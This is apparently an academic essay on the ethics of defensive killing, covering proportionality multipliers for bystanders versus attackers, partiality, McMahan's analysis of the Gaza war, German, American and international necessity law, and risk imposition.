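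One argument for the constant multiplier is that the rescuer could get most of the benefit without killing anyone. Restraining the caretaker gives each person in the room a 0.5 chance of survival. Killing him adds only 0.4 to that chance, and this gain has to justify killing him instead of breaking his rib. With four people in the room, the gain is worth 160, which would not justify killing a bystander if it were the only benefit at stake. On the switch-off view, she can pass the threshold by counting benefits that she could have achieved by restraining him.

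The constant multiplier also fits McMahan's verdict that a third party should kill ten attackers, with a 99% chance of saving 100 people, rather than kill one attacker and two bystanders, which would certainly save them. Killing the two bystanders would be proportionate, so on the switch-off view their deaths count at face value, 100 units each. If an attacker's death counts as 30 units, killing one attacker and two bystanders does 230 units of harm and killing ten attackers does 300, so the option that kills the bystanders does less harm and is more likely to work. The switch-off view would yield McMahan's verdict only if an attacker's death counted at less than about a ninth of its face value.

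The constant multiplier rarely changes the verdict in catastrophes. With a million people in the room, raising the chance of success by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth 10,000 units, far more than 294. The switch-off view is still more appealing in these cases, because tripling the harm to one person may seem excessive when a million lives are at stake, and people often say that the ordinary rules no longer apply in such emergencies. But the views disagree only when the extra benefit is between one and three times the extra harm, and in that range it is reasonable to think that the caretaker's right should still count.

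### The objection that any threshold is arbitrary

If a rescuer may kill one person to save five, it is natural to ask why she may not do it to save four. Any answer seems arbitrary, because the fifth person's life is worth no more than the fourth's. Absolutists and consequentialists avoid this objection, since neither needs a number between one and infinity. (Absolutists do have to say how large a risk of killing someone their prohibition covers.)

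Part of the objection is about sharp boundaries, and the usual reply is that thresholds can be vague. There is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald, but some men are clearly bald. Similarly, there may be no exact number of lives that must be saved to justify killing one person, even though two are clearly too few and 10,000 are clearly enough.

The just war theorist Michael Walzer has related doubts about proportionality in war. He calls it "a fool's game" because people dispute the casualty figures and there is no single answer to the question "proportional to what?" McMahan (2024) replies in *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel’s Invasion of Gaza, 2023–2024* with the case of a woman who can save someone from a murderer only by throwing a grenade that will kill 100 bystanders. She doesn't intend their deaths and takes the one precaution available, at some risk to herself.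 Throwing the grenade is still wrong, and McMahan thinks only disproportionality can explain why. So an act can be clearly disproportionate even if nobody can say exactly where the limit is.

The constant-multiplier view explains well why one more life should make such a difference, which vagueness does not. In the gas example with restraint at 0.5, the extra benefit of killing the caretaker is 280 units with seven people, short of the required 294, and 320 with eight. The eighth person matters as much as each of the others, but happens to bring the total above the threshold. The switch-off view can't offer this explanation. With three people in the room, it forbids killing the caretaker even though the extra benefit of 120 units already exceeds the extra harm of 98. When a fourth person enters, the killing suddenly becomes permissible, with a surplus of 62 units. A defender could make the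 constraint fade gradually instead of switching off, but would then need to explain how quickly it fades.

Critics can still ask why the multiplier should be 3 and not 2 or 20. Deontologists might reply that consequentialists also need weights, for example to decide how many broken ribs are as bad as a death, and that a multiplier of 1 isn't neutral, because it implies that the caretaker's right adds nothing. These replies are fair, but they don't show which multiplier is correct. Deontologists need one more number than consequentialists do, and the main evidence for it is people's judgments about cases, which vary a lot, as McMahan's own figures of five and twenty lives illustrate. It seems reasonable to believe there is a threshold, but not to be very confident about where it is.

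### Partiality

So far the rescuer has had no personal connection to anyone involved. Many people think victims may give extra weight to their own lives, and parents to their children's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers disagree about how this permission works. Quong treats it as a separate justification, alongside liability and lesser-evil justifications. Lazar thinks our duties to people close to us give their interests extra weight when we defend them, which changes what counts as the lesser evil.

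On either view, much less averted harm can be enough to justify killing the caretaker. Suppose the only person in the room is the rescuer's son, and she may give his life four times the weight of a stranger's. If she has no milder option, killing the caretaker is proportionate, because saving her son counts for as much as saving four strangers did. If she could restrain the caretaker instead, the constant-multiplier view would still require her to do so, but the switch-off view would let her kill him. The caretaker has done nothing to deserve less protection than if a stranger's son had been in the room.

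Defenders of partiality usually accept some limit. McMahan reports that some would allow a person to kill one innocent bystander as a side effect of saving his own life, and others two, but few would allow three. McMahan himself thinks a person may save his own life instead of two strangers' lives, but may not kill a bystander to save himself. The encyclopedia describes a difficulty for this position. If a person's own life has extra weight when he decides whom to save, it is hard to see why it should have none when he decides whether to harm someone. The constraint against harming makes harm harder to justify, but that doesn't show that partiality is irrelevant to whether harm is justified. Defenders of partiality, however, have trouble limiting the permission they defend.

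Steinhoff takes a middle position in *When May Soldiers Participate in War?* He thinks people may give special weight to themselves and those they are responsible for, particularly when their actions prevent other innocent people from being saved. They have less freedom to do this when they directly harm innocent people, for instance by bombing a factory with civilians nearby. This view protects Billy and the caretaker more than a general permission to be partial would.

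It is also unclear who else can use the permission. McMahan argues that a victim can't transfer it to a passer-by just by asking for help, so he can't transfer it to a bodyguard by hiring one either. But McMahan finds it more plausible that a parent may kill a bystander to save her child than that a person may do so to save himself, because close relationships matter morally in a way that self-interest doesn't. A mother might therefore be allowed to kill a bystander to save her adult son when he wouldn't be allowed to do so himself.

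On the most permissive assumptions McMahan considers defensible, a citizen could kill up to three bystanders to save her own life and could transfer that permission to soldiers defending her. The soldiers' own relationship to her would allow them to kill another two or three, so they could kill five or six bystanders to save one citizen. On the most restrictive assumptions, soldiers would have to save about five citizens for each bystander they killed. The number of bystanders soldiers may kill for each citizen saved therefore differs by a factor of at least 25.

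### Whether anyone must act, and whether the victim may resist

An act that passes the threshold is permissible, but it may not be required. Frowe argues that the engineer in Trolley is usually required to turn the trolley. People have a duty to save others when they can do so with little sacrifice and without disproportionately harming anyone else, and a lesser-evil justification implies that the harm to the workman is not disproportionate. Most philosophers who have discussed the question, including Kerah Gordon-Solmon and Theron Pummer, think the engineer may refuse, on the grounds that she can't be morally required to kill the workman. They then have to explain why the ordinary duty to rescue doesn't apply. But Frowe's view makes the arbitrariness objection more troubling, since adding one person to the track could turn a forbidden killing into a required one.

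The victim's right to resist is just as controversial. In one of Steinhoff's cases, a vigilante, Bob, is about to shoot a hitman who will otherwise murder fifteen witnesses the next day. Bob has only a shotgun, and the pellets will also kill Juanita and her two young daughters nearby. Saving fifteen people while killing three bystanders meets the familiar five-to-one ratio. Steinhoff thinks that Bob's act may well be justified, but that Juanita is permitted to kill him to protect herself and her daughters. He adds that an impartial third party would not be permitted to help her.

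Some philosophers, including Rodin, explain this by saying that a person who threatens to infringe someone's rights is liable to defensive harm even if he is justified. They point out that he would owe his victim compensation. But a right to compensation doesn't always include a right to resist. If the government demolishes people's houses to build a road, they are entitled to payment but may not fight off the builders. McMahan and Quong deny that justified threateners are liable. Quong still thinks the workman may kill the engineer to save himself, at least if this doesn't stop the five from being saved.

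If Juanita may resist, her right does more than increase the weight of her injuries. A culpable attacker may not fight off a justified defender even when the defender is about to harm him greatly, so no multiplier on the weight of his injuries would give him the permission to resist that Juanita has.

### An example from the war in Gaza

McMahan's 2024 article on Israel's war in Gaza shows how disputes about weights affect a verdict. McMahan considers Hamas's war unjust and accepts that Israel had a right to defend its citizens against Hamas, but he argues that Israel's war was disproportionate and unnecessary. According to *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel’s Invasion of Gaza* (Lucas 2025), he grants for the sake of argument that Israeli soldiers may kill five Gazan civilians as a side effect of saving one Israeli civilian, and assumes that they killed no more than 24,000 innocent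 civilians. The war would then have had to save 4,800 Israeli civilians to be proportionate. Hamas killed 695 Israeli civilians in the attack of 7 October 2023, along with 373 members of the security forces and 71 foreigners. Those deaths are relevant only as evidence of what Hamas might do in future, because proportionality compares the harm a war inflicts with the harm it prevents.

Lucas objects that McMahan underestimates the bond between soldiers and citizens and takes too narrow a view of civilian responsibility. McMahan considers whether Gazans are responsible because they voted for Hamas or accept its rule, but answers that nearly half of them are children and that the adults have little influence over Hamas. Lucas draws on Steinhoff's idea of reciprocity, which holds that civilians who applaud the killing of innocent people have less standing to complain when others give less weight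 to those civilians' lives. Lucas accepts that applauding would not make them legitimate targets, but thinks it could make harming them as a side effect easier to justify.

Lucas also thinks that benefits other than saving lives count. If Hamas seized Israeli territory after all the residents had safely left, he argues, Israel could still justifiably respond with force, even if this killed some innocent Gazans, because sovereignty matters too. He would also count deterrence and long-term security. McMahan replies that using civilian deaths to deter other countries is terrorism. Rodin's principle would also exclude deterrence achieved this way, since the benefit comes from the harm itself. Lucas says the operations that restored Israel's deterrence were precise strikes that killed few or no civilians. This supports counting deterrence in favour of those strikes, but it gives less support to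 operations that killed many civilians.

Changing the weights greatly changes the required number. If soldiers had to save five citizens for every civilian they killed, the war would have had to save 120,000 people instead of 4,800. If instead every Gazan adult's death counted half as much, and children made up the same share of the dead as of the population, the figure would fall to about 3,500. That is still about five times the number of Israeli civilians killed on 7 October, so a defender of the war would need to show that it prevented several attacks on that scale or achieved other goods important enough to make up the difference. McMahan defends his original arguments in two further articles, *A Reply to Statman’s Defense of Israel’s War in Gaza* (2025) and *Israel’s War Against Gazans* (2025), the second of which answers Lucas.

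## How law separates defence from harm to uninvolved people

If the distinction between harming attackers and harming bystanders were unworkable, that should become clear when legislators try to codify it, because judges have to decide cases using a threshold that philosophers can leave vague. German law states the distinction more explicitly than most countries' laws do.

### Four German rules

Section 32 of the *German Criminal Code* permits any defensive act "which is necessary to avert a present unlawful attack on oneself or another". According to a summary by the law professor Heinrich (2025), defence against the attacker generally involves no balancing of interests, so the defender doesn't have to show that what she protects is worth more than what she damages. Steinhoff (2016), in *Proportionality in Self-Defense*, quotes the adage behind this rule, "Right need not yield to wrong",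 and explains that right need not yield for the aggressor's benefit, though it may have to for the benefit of innocent people.

Section 34 covers other emergencies. Someone facing a danger that "cannot otherwise be averted" may harm another person's interests only if "the protected interest substantially outweighs the one interfered with", and only by adequate means. This is close to McMahan's formula for a lesser-evil justification. To justify using the grenade, Victor would need section 32 for Andy's injuries and section 34 for Billy's. Saving Victor's life probably substantially outweighs Billy's broken arm, but it can't outweigh Billy's life. German lawyers generally deny that even saving several lives substantially outweighs taking one.

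The Civil Code makes a similar distinction for property. Under section 228, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English version, a person may damage the thing that threatens her if the damage is "not out of proportion to the danger". Under section 904, the owner of a thing that has nothing to do with the danger must put up with damage to it only if the threatened harm is "disproportionately great" compared with that damage.

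Suppose a dog worth €600 is about to kill a sheep worth €400. The law probably allows the shepherd to shoot the dog, because the loss of the dog is not out of proportion to the loss of the sheep. But if she could stop the dog only by throwing a passer-by's violin at it, she wouldn't be allowed to use a €600 violin, or even a €300 one. In effect, the law multiplies damage to the dog by less than one and damage to the violin by well over one.

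The dog's owner may be entirely blameless, so section 228 resembles Thomson's causal account of liability more than McMahan's. *Übersicht* (Kunovic, Wache and Degen 2025), a handout for law students in Freiburg, divides section 34 in the same way, according to whether the danger comes from the sphere of the person harmed. Someone like the woman falling down the well isn't attacking anyone in the sense of section 32, because she isn't acting at all, but she is the source of the danger. German law can therefore put her in a category between the murderer and the bystander, where Bazargan puts people who are partly responsible.

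The violin's owner "may require compensation", but section 904 doesn't specify who has to pay, the question Bazargan-Forward raised about the bystander's broken arm. *Von Schiffen, Stürmen, Stegen und Schäden* (de la Durantaye 2014) compares the section with the American doctrine of private necessity, which covers cases such as a ship damaging somebody's dock in a storm.

German law also determines whether the victim may resist. Section 32 permits defence only against an unlawful attack, and an act justified under section 34 is not unlawful. So if the engineer's act were justified, the workman could not lawfully fight her off, much as Frowe argues. Section 35 excuses some acts of partiality without justifying them. A person who commits an unlawful act to save herself, a relative or someone close to her from a danger to life, limb or liberty "acts without guilt", but the act remains unlawful.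 A mother who kills the caretaker to save her son might therefore escape punishment, but the caretaker could lawfully defend himself.

### Shooting down a hijacked aircraft

In January 2003 an armed man hijacked a light aircraft, circled over Frankfurt and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. He turned out to be confused and acting alone, and he landed after the authorities met his demands. In response to this incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001, the German parliament passed a law allowing the defence minister to order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if there was reason to assume that someone would use it to kill people, and if nothing else could avert the danger.

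The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared the provision void. The court held that the state may not authorise the killing of innocent passengers and crew, because this treats them as "mere objects" of a rescue operation for other people. It rejected several ways around this:

- Passengers do not consent to being shot down by boarding a plane, an idea the court called "an entirely preposterous fiction".
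- It makes no difference that they may be about to die anyway, because the constitution protects a life regardless of how long it will last.
- The hijackers do not turn them into part of a weapon.
- The state's duty to protect people on the ground allows it to use only constitutional means.

The court did not decide whether people might have a duty to sacrifice their lives for the community if an attack threatened the existence of the state, because the provision dealt with lesser emergencies.

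The ruling is much stricter than the thresholds that moderate philosophers propose. If a plane carrying 100 passengers were about to kill 3,000 people, shooting it down would save 30 people for each passenger killed, and McMahan assumed for illustration that 20 would be enough when the deaths are a side effect. The court describes the passengers' deaths as a means of saving others, but in the philosophers' sense they are a side effect, since shooting down the plane would work just as well if the hijackers were alone on board. The ruling therefore depends on the court's idea of dignity as well as the usual principle against using people as means. The court decided only what parliament may authorise in advance, and expressly left open how criminal law should treat a minister who gave the order anyway.

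The court saw no such objection to shooting down a plane with only attackers on board. It reasoned that holding attackers responsible for what they started respects them as people who make their own choices. They can also end the danger to themselves at any time by giving up their plan, which in the court's words "lowers the weight" of the interference with their right to life. The court still required the force to be necessary, meaning that no equally effective but less harmful means was available, and told decision-makers to consider people whom falling debris might kill.

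Lazar could represent the treatment of the attackers with a multiplier below one. The treatment of the passengers is harder to represent this way, because the court ruled out comparing totals rather than giving the passengers' lives a higher weight. For killings by the state, German constitutional law thus applies a different test to innocent people than to attackers.

The court also treated uncertainty differently in the two cases. Pilots and cabin crew told it that officials on the ground would mostly be acting on suspicion. The court thought this made killing passengers even less acceptable. When nobody else appears to be on board, however, it assigned the remaining uncertainty to the people flying the plane, who can show they are harmless by turning away or landing. (The court in any case struck down the whole provision, including the part about attackers, because the federal parliament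 had no power to pass it.)

### The American model code

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures, separates the two justifications but sets a lower bar for necessity. Section 3.04 permits force that a person believes is immediately necessary to protect herself against unlawful force. She may use deadly force only if she believes it is necessary to prevent death, serious bodily injury, kidnapping or rape, and she must usually retreat first if she knows she can do so in complete safety. Otherwise she doesn't have to weigh her attacker's life against the harm he threatens, so she may kill a kidnapper even if she expects him to release her unharmed.

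Section 3.02 covers a "choice of evils". Hawaii Revised Statutes' *Choice of evils* follows it closely but adds that the harm must be imminent. It justifies conduct if the harm avoided "is greater than that sought to be prevented by the law defining the offense". The harm avoided doesn't have to be "substantially" greater, so on its face the test would let the engineer turn the trolley onto one workman to save two people. A legislature can rule the defence out for particular cases, but the general test is the consequentialist one.

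The code nevertheless protects bystanders in another way, through section 3.09. A defender who is justified in using force against an attacker, but recklessly or negligently injures an innocent person, cannot use that justification against a charge of recklessness or negligence towards that person. If Victor throws his grenade carelessly, he can plead self-defence for what he did to Andy but not for his carelessness towards Billy.

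Few places have adopted the choice-of-evils rule as written. Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* documents that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any general necessity defence, and that the states with one restrict it heavily. Hoffheimer concludes that the code's version is "bad law almost everywhere", despite its prominence in academic discussion. Legislators have apparently been much less willing than the drafters to let people break the law whenever doing so prevents more harm than it causes.

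### States that plead necessity

The same two pleas exist between countries. Their modern form is set out in the UN General Assembly's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Under Article 21, an act that would otherwise breach an international obligation is not wrongful if it is a lawful measure of self-defence under the UN Charter. Article 25 covers necessity, which a state may plead even against a country that has done nothing to it. In its commentary on the articles, the International Law Commission (2001) treats this as one of the features that make necessity exceptional, since self-defence depends on what the other state did first.

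Article 25 is correspondingly hard to satisfy. The act must be the "only way" to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and it must not "seriously impair an essential interest" of the states to which the obligation is owed, or of the international community. According to the commentary, a state cannot plead necessity if it had another lawful option, even a more costly or less convenient one. Lazar's test would let a state slightly harm an uninvolved country to avoid an enormous expense, but Article 25 would not if the state had a lawful way to meet the danger.

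The leading case concerns a 1977 treaty in which Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to jointly build dams and power plants on the Danube, at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. In 1989 Hungary suspended work and later abandoned its part of the project, arguing that the dams endangered Budapest's drinking water and the wetlands upstream. Hungary could not plead self-defence, because Czechoslovakia had attacked nobody and wanted only what the treaty promised. It pleaded ecological necessity instead, and accepted that it would owe compensation even if the plea succeeded.

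The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity in its 1997 judgment in the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* case. It accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest, but found the dangers too uncertain in 1989 to be a grave and imminent peril. The court held that a distant peril can count as imminent, but only if it is already established that the peril will certainly occur. Hungary also had other options. It could have regularly dumped gravel into the river below the dam to counteract riverbed erosion, and treated river water for Budapest to drink. Both would have cost more, but the court did not consider that decisive.

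### People who create their own emergencies

The court also held that even a genuine state of necessity would not have helped Hungary, because Hungary had contributed to it by act or omission. Hungary had signed the treaty, and in February 1989, three months before it first suspended work, it had agreed to speed the project up. Article 25 likewise bars a state from relying on necessity if it contributed to the situation, though the commentary limits this to substantial contributions.

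Domestic rules vary in how much they hold against someone who helped to cause the danger:

| Rule | Who suffers the harm | Effect of having helped to cause the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Model Penal Code 3.04 | An attacker | A defender loses the right to use deadly force if she provoked the attack in order to kill or seriously injure someone |
| Model Penal Code 3.02 | Anyone | A reckless or negligent person loses the defence against charges for which recklessness or negligence is enough |
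| German Criminal Code 35 | Anyone | A person who could be expected to accept the danger because she caused it loses the excuse, though a court may reduce her sentence |
| German Civil Code 228 | The owner of the dangerous thing | A person at fault for the danger must pay damages |

In the American code, carelessness is enough to weaken a plea of necessity, but only a plan to cause death or serious injury takes away the right to deadly self-defence. This fits fairly well with Haeg's view that historical necessity protects blameless people but not culpable attackers. The German rules on property are similar. The owner of a dangerous dog gets damages only if the person who shot it was at fault for the danger, but the owner of the violin can claim compensation either way.

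The American rule also allows people to avert a disaster they carelessly caused. Suppose a camper carelessly starts a forest fire and can save a village only by burning down a stranger's cabin to make a firebreak. If his carelessness ruled out the defence altogether, he could not lawfully save the village. Under section 3.02 he can still plead necessity if prosecutors charge him with deliberately destroying the cabin, but not if they charge him with an offence that requires only negligence. He may therefore save the village and still be held liable for endangering it. Article 25 is stricter, since a state that contributed substantially to its emergency cannot plead necessity at all.

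### Soldiers and civilians

McMahan points out that the law of armed conflict also has two separate rules against needless harm. One forbids causing more harm to civilians than a military aim requires. The other forbids weapons and methods that cause enemy combatants "superfluous injury" or "unnecessary suffering", and the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court lists their use as a war crime in Article 8(2)(b)(xx).

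The law of war also gives civilians, but not enemy soldiers, the protection of a proportionality limit. Article 51(5)(b) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits attacks that can be expected to cause civilian losses excessive in relation to the military advantage, and Article 8(2)(b)(iv) of the Rome Statute contains a similar rule. No equivalent rule requires a commander to weigh the advantage against the lives of the enemy soldiers he will kill. He may kill a hundred of them to take a minor hill, provided he doesn't use weapons that make them suffer needlessly.

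The legal line between combatants and civilians does not match the moral line between people who are liable to attack and people who are not. Soldiers fighting for a just cause are combatants, but on McMahan's view they have done nothing to make themselves liable. The law can sort people by uniform much more reliably than by responsibility, and both sides can accept a rule that doesn't depend on who is in the right.

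### Law as evidence

Sections 228 and 904 have been in force since the German Civil Code took effect in 1900, so the distinction is old and courts can apply it. But lawyers have sometimes blurred it. In 1837 British forces entered American territory and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer that had been supplying rebels in Canada. Writers on international law usually cite the incident as a precedent for self-defence, but the International Law Commission's commentary classes it as a plea of necessity, since the United States had not attacked Britain. The surviving arguments would fit either plea. As McMahan recounts, the American side denied that the attack was necessary, and the British replied that they had acted at night to reduce the loss of life.

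An old and workable legal rule can still be wrong. German courts in the Weimar Republic applied the principle "Right need not yield to wrong" so strictly that, as Steinhoff reports, a man could lawfully shoot at an apple thief if he had no other way to stop him. Those courts clearly separated attackers from bystanders, but they gave attackers almost no protection. Legislators also choose rules for reasons that have little to do with what people owe one another, such as keeping the rules simple or preventing false pleas.

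Legal systems also disagree about the threshold. Common-law necessity may in principle accept a small net gain, but judges have often resisted this, especially in murder cases. In 1884 an English court convicted two shipwrecked sailors, Dudley and Stephens, of murder for killing a dying cabin boy so that they and a third man could eat him and survive. The Model Penal Code and Hawaii's statute still allow a small net gain to suffice, while Germany's section 34 requires a substantial one. An engineer who turned a trolley onto one workman to save two people might therefore be justified in Hawaii but not in Germany. Steinhoff argues that the scope of people's rights depends partly on social facts that differ between societies, which might explain why one country protects thieves more than another. It is much less plausible that such facts make the workman's right not to be killed weaker in Hawaii.

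## Applying the test to risks and to people not yet born

The rescuer in the gas example knows whom she would harm and how badly. A driver setting off for the cinema knows neither, because she exposes everyone she passes to a tiny chance of death, and on almost every journey nobody dies. To apply the necessity test to her, we have to know whether exposing people to a risk infringes their rights. If it doesn't, the bystander's multiplier doesn't apply, and an ordinary comparison of harms and benefits is enough.

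### Whether imposing a risk infringes a right

Bowen (2021), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, describes a woman whose housemate comes into her room while she is asleep and plays Russian roulette on her. The gun doesn't fire and she never finds out. He still seems to have wronged her, which suggests that people have rights against risk as well as harm. It is less clear what such a right would protect. Bowen argues that a risk is rarely or never a harm in itself, so its moral importance must lie elsewhere. Oberdiek (2012), in *The Moral Significance of Risking*, says that theorists have overlooked the question of why risking harm to others needs justifying at all. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, suggests that people have an interest in security, meaning an interest in avoiding wrongful harm reliably rather than by luck. The housemate damaged that interest even though the gun didn't fire.

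Robert Nozick raised the problem that if every risk infringed a right as strong as the right against the harm itself, nobody would be permitted to drive or light a stove. The usual reply is that the right against a tiny risk is weak, so even an evening at the cinema can override it. But people who infringe a right normally owe something afterwards, as the person who broke open the drug box does, and nobody thinks a careful driver owes an apology to each pedestrian she passes.

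Perhaps people have rights only against harm, so a risk infringes a right only if the harm occurs. The careful driver then owes nothing unless she hits someone. But on this view the housemate infringed no right either, and the driver can't know before she sets off whether she will infringe one. She can at best weigh a possible infringement by its probability.

Frowe develops a more plausible version. She thinks the pedestrian has no right that the driver stay at home but keeps a right not to be run over. People may take certain risks for their own benefit only if they are willing to bear the losses if things go wrong. The driver must therefore pay for any fence she knocks down, and if her car is about to kill the pedestrian, she isn't allowed to stop the pedestrian from blowing it up. Frowe also thinks that imposing a risk can wrong someone even if nobody gets hurt, as when a person flicks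 a switch for no reason, knowing that it might burn somebody.

Quong holds that a risk infringes no right if it belongs to a fair and generally beneficial practice. The risks must not fall disproportionately on some groups, the harms must be side effects, and the benefits everyone gets must make the risks acceptable. He thinks careful driving qualifies, since even people without cars take buses and receive deliveries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this assessment of the practice shapes what rights people have in the first place.

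Frowe objects that Quong counts the risks of one journey but the benefits of all driving. He wouldn't accept the general safety of driving as a justification for driving on a dangerously icy road, so it is odd to let a driver justify a trip to the cinema by pointing to other people's bus services. If turning on the light in an operating theatre has a 1% chance of burning a bystander, the surgeon can cite her patient's life to justify the risk, but someone who imposes the same risk to light his hallway can't. Frowe also compares a driver, a horse rider and a hunter who each impose a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a pedestrian for an enjoyable afternoon. All three seem equally justified, although society benefits far more from cars than from recreational shooting.

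This is a good objection to using the benefits of one journey to justify another. But fair practices may still matter because their members impose similar risks on one another. Lazar thinks such risks disrespect nobody, because everyone would consent to them if asked. He applies this argument only to small, roughly reciprocal risks, and denies that it could justify a significant risk of killing anyone. A review in the online law journal Jotwell of Oberdiek's book on risk likewise notes that most people are sometimes drivers and sometimes pedestrians, and that someone who never drives has a stronger complaint.

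Whether a risk infringes a right affects how strict the necessity test is. Within a fair practice, a driver mainly owes others the duties of care that go with it. Burri (2019), in *Morally Permissible Risk Imposition and Liability to Defensive Harm*, defines a foreseeably risky activity as one that people may engage in only if they fulfil such duties. A driver who maintains her brakes and keeps to the speed limit doesn't have to show that she couldn't have taken the train. If the risk does infringe a right, she has to compare the car with the train and weigh the extra risk to pedestrians as a risk to innocent bystanders.

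### Multiplying by the probability

The simplest way to extend a constraint to risk is to multiply its weight by the probability of harm. If harm to a bystander counts triple, killing the caretaker counts as 300 units, so a 10% chance of killing him counts as 30.

Suppose a mosquito-borne disease is killing farm workers, and the government can stop it only by spraying a nearby city where the mosquitoes breed. The city's ten million residents are not at risk from the disease, but the spray would give each of them an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal reaction. Each resident's risk is small, but the government should expect ten residents to die, and the chance that nobody dies is only about 1 in 22,000. At full strength, the spray would save 40 farm workers. At half strength, it would halve the residents' risk and save 30 workers.

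With deaths among the residents counted triple, the full-strength spray inflicts 3,000 units of harm and averts 4,000, so it is proportionate. But it inflicts 1,500 more units than the half-strength spray and averts only 1,000 more, so it is unnecessary. If the residents had no right against the risk, their deaths would count only once. The extra harm inflicted would then be 500 units, less than the extra 1,000 averted, and the government could use the full strength.

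Multiplying ignores how the deaths are grouped. Suppose the spray is normally harmless, but there is a one-in-a-million chance that the whole batch is contaminated and will kill all ten million residents. The expected number of deaths is still ten, even though almost certainly nobody will die, whereas in the original case somebody almost certainly would.

Absolutists can't weight a constraint by the probability of breaching it, because if the constraint has infinite weight, so does any chance of a breach. They would forbid almost everything if they ruled out every act that might breach it, and almost nothing if they ruled out only acts that are certain to. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith develop this problem with the case of a skier who is about to cause an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save them is to shoot him, and we don't know whether he is doing it on purpose.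 A natural compromise permits shooting if the chance that he is innocent is below some threshold, say 5%. Now suppose there are two skiers, each endangering a different group of ten, and each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent. The rule permits us to shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is nearly 8%, so the rule seems to forbid shooting both.

Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, reply that constraints protect individuals, not combinations of people. Neither skier is more than 4% likely to be innocent, so on their view we may shoot both. This keeps the threshold, but by the same reasoning the constraint would not apply to the spraying case, since no resident faces more than a one-in-a-million risk. Absolutists could also ignore any sufficiently small chance of breaching a duty, which Barrington (2022), in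 *Deontological decision theory*, calls discounting. They would then have to decide whether to apply discounting to each resident's risk, which is tiny, or to the chance of killing somebody, which is over 99.99%. Moderates with a finite multiplier avoid the problem because they can add up the weighted risks to the two skiers or to the ten million residents.

Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, argues that deontologists still should not multiply. Multiplying makes sense for someone trying to maximize some value, such as an investor comparing expected returns. But on the kind of deontology Tenenbaum defends, "do not kill" is a rule about how to act, not an instruction to keep the number of killings down.

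Tenenbaum gives the example of a man who wants to drive a truck across farmland where children often play, and who can't see them because they are too short. Tenenbaum thinks the man may not do this to sell his wheat, or even to deliver food to starving people during the school holidays, when the danger to the children is greatest. But at harvest time, when the farmers strictly keep children out, he may drive the food across and is probably required to. The probabilities matter, but it doesn't follow that there is a fixed rate at which saving starving people justifies endangering children. On Tenenbaum's alternative account, a change in the risk changes what the man is doing, so different rules apply.

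Similarly, Tenenbaum could say that the government is endangering ten million people, which is a different act from killing ten. This seems right, but it doesn't settle whether saving ten more farm workers is worth five more expected deaths. The government can't apply the necessity test without a way to compare the two. Lazar acknowledges in *Duty and Doubt* that deontologists "have offered no systematic account" of decisions under uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that critics have accused consequentialism of lacking a plausible account too.

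### Riskier killings

In *Risky Killing*, Lazar argues that the risk of killing someone also affects how wrong the killing is if it happens. A demolition worker, Allie, blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, she thought there was a 1% chance that somebody was in there. In the other, she had heard a voice and put the chance at 80%. Lazar thinks Allie is more to blame in the second version and also wrongs Bruce more. By going ahead at 80%, she shows that she values not killing an innocent person at no more than 1.25 times the profit from clearing the site. At 1%, she could value it at up to 100 times the profit. Going ahead at 80% also makes Bruce's survival depend more on luck.

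The same applies to uncertainty about whether someone is liable. Lazar supposes that intentionally killing an innocent person counts as 100 units of wrong if the killer was certain he was innocent and 50 if she was certain he was liable. If a target is 50% likely to be innocent, killing him if he is innocent counts as 75, so the expected wrong is 37.5 rather than the unadjusted 50. A goal worth 40 units would justify killing him only with this adjustment. Lazar (2015) uses this idea to explain why killing innocent civilians is worse than killing innocent soldiers, since civilians are almost always more likely to be innocent.

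Lazar's view makes the necessity test stricter in one respect. If someone can reach the same end by killing either of two innocent people, she must kill the one who seemed less likely to be innocent, because killing the other would be needlessly wrong. But his view is lenient towards people who sincerely misjudge the risk, because it uses the killer's own probabilities. If Allie is sane and sincerely mistakes a human cry in central London for the call of a bushbaby, she wrongs Bruce less than if she had recognised it. Lazar excludes estimates that are insincere or self-deceiving.

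It isn't obvious how to apply this to the spray. Lazar says he has no settled view, but he is inclined to count the chance that an act kills some innocent person, not each individual's chance of being killed. The spray is almost certain to kill somebody, so on this view each death would count in full. If the only danger were a contaminated batch, the chance of killing anyone would be one in a million, so each death would count for less. That is hard to accept, because a contaminated batch would kill an entire city.

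### Each person's prospects or the outcome

Contractualists think an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. They usually compare people's objections one by one instead of adding them up, but they disagree about how to count risks. Johann Frick defends the *ex ante* view, on which people's objections depend on their prospects before the act. T. M. Scanlon originally held the *ex post* view, on which objections depend on what actually happens to someone, however unlikely it was to happen to that person in particular.

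The *ex ante* view is most attractive when the same people face the risks and get the benefits. Suppose the disease threatens the city's residents, not farm workers. The full-strength spray then lowers each resident's chance of death by four in a million and raises it by one in a million, for a net reduction of three in a million. The half-strength spray gives a net reduction of only 2.5 in a million. Every resident has better prospects with the full-strength spray, so it is strange to forbid it by counting deaths from the spray triple. This fits McMahan's view that harming someone is easier to justify when it spares the same person a greater harm.

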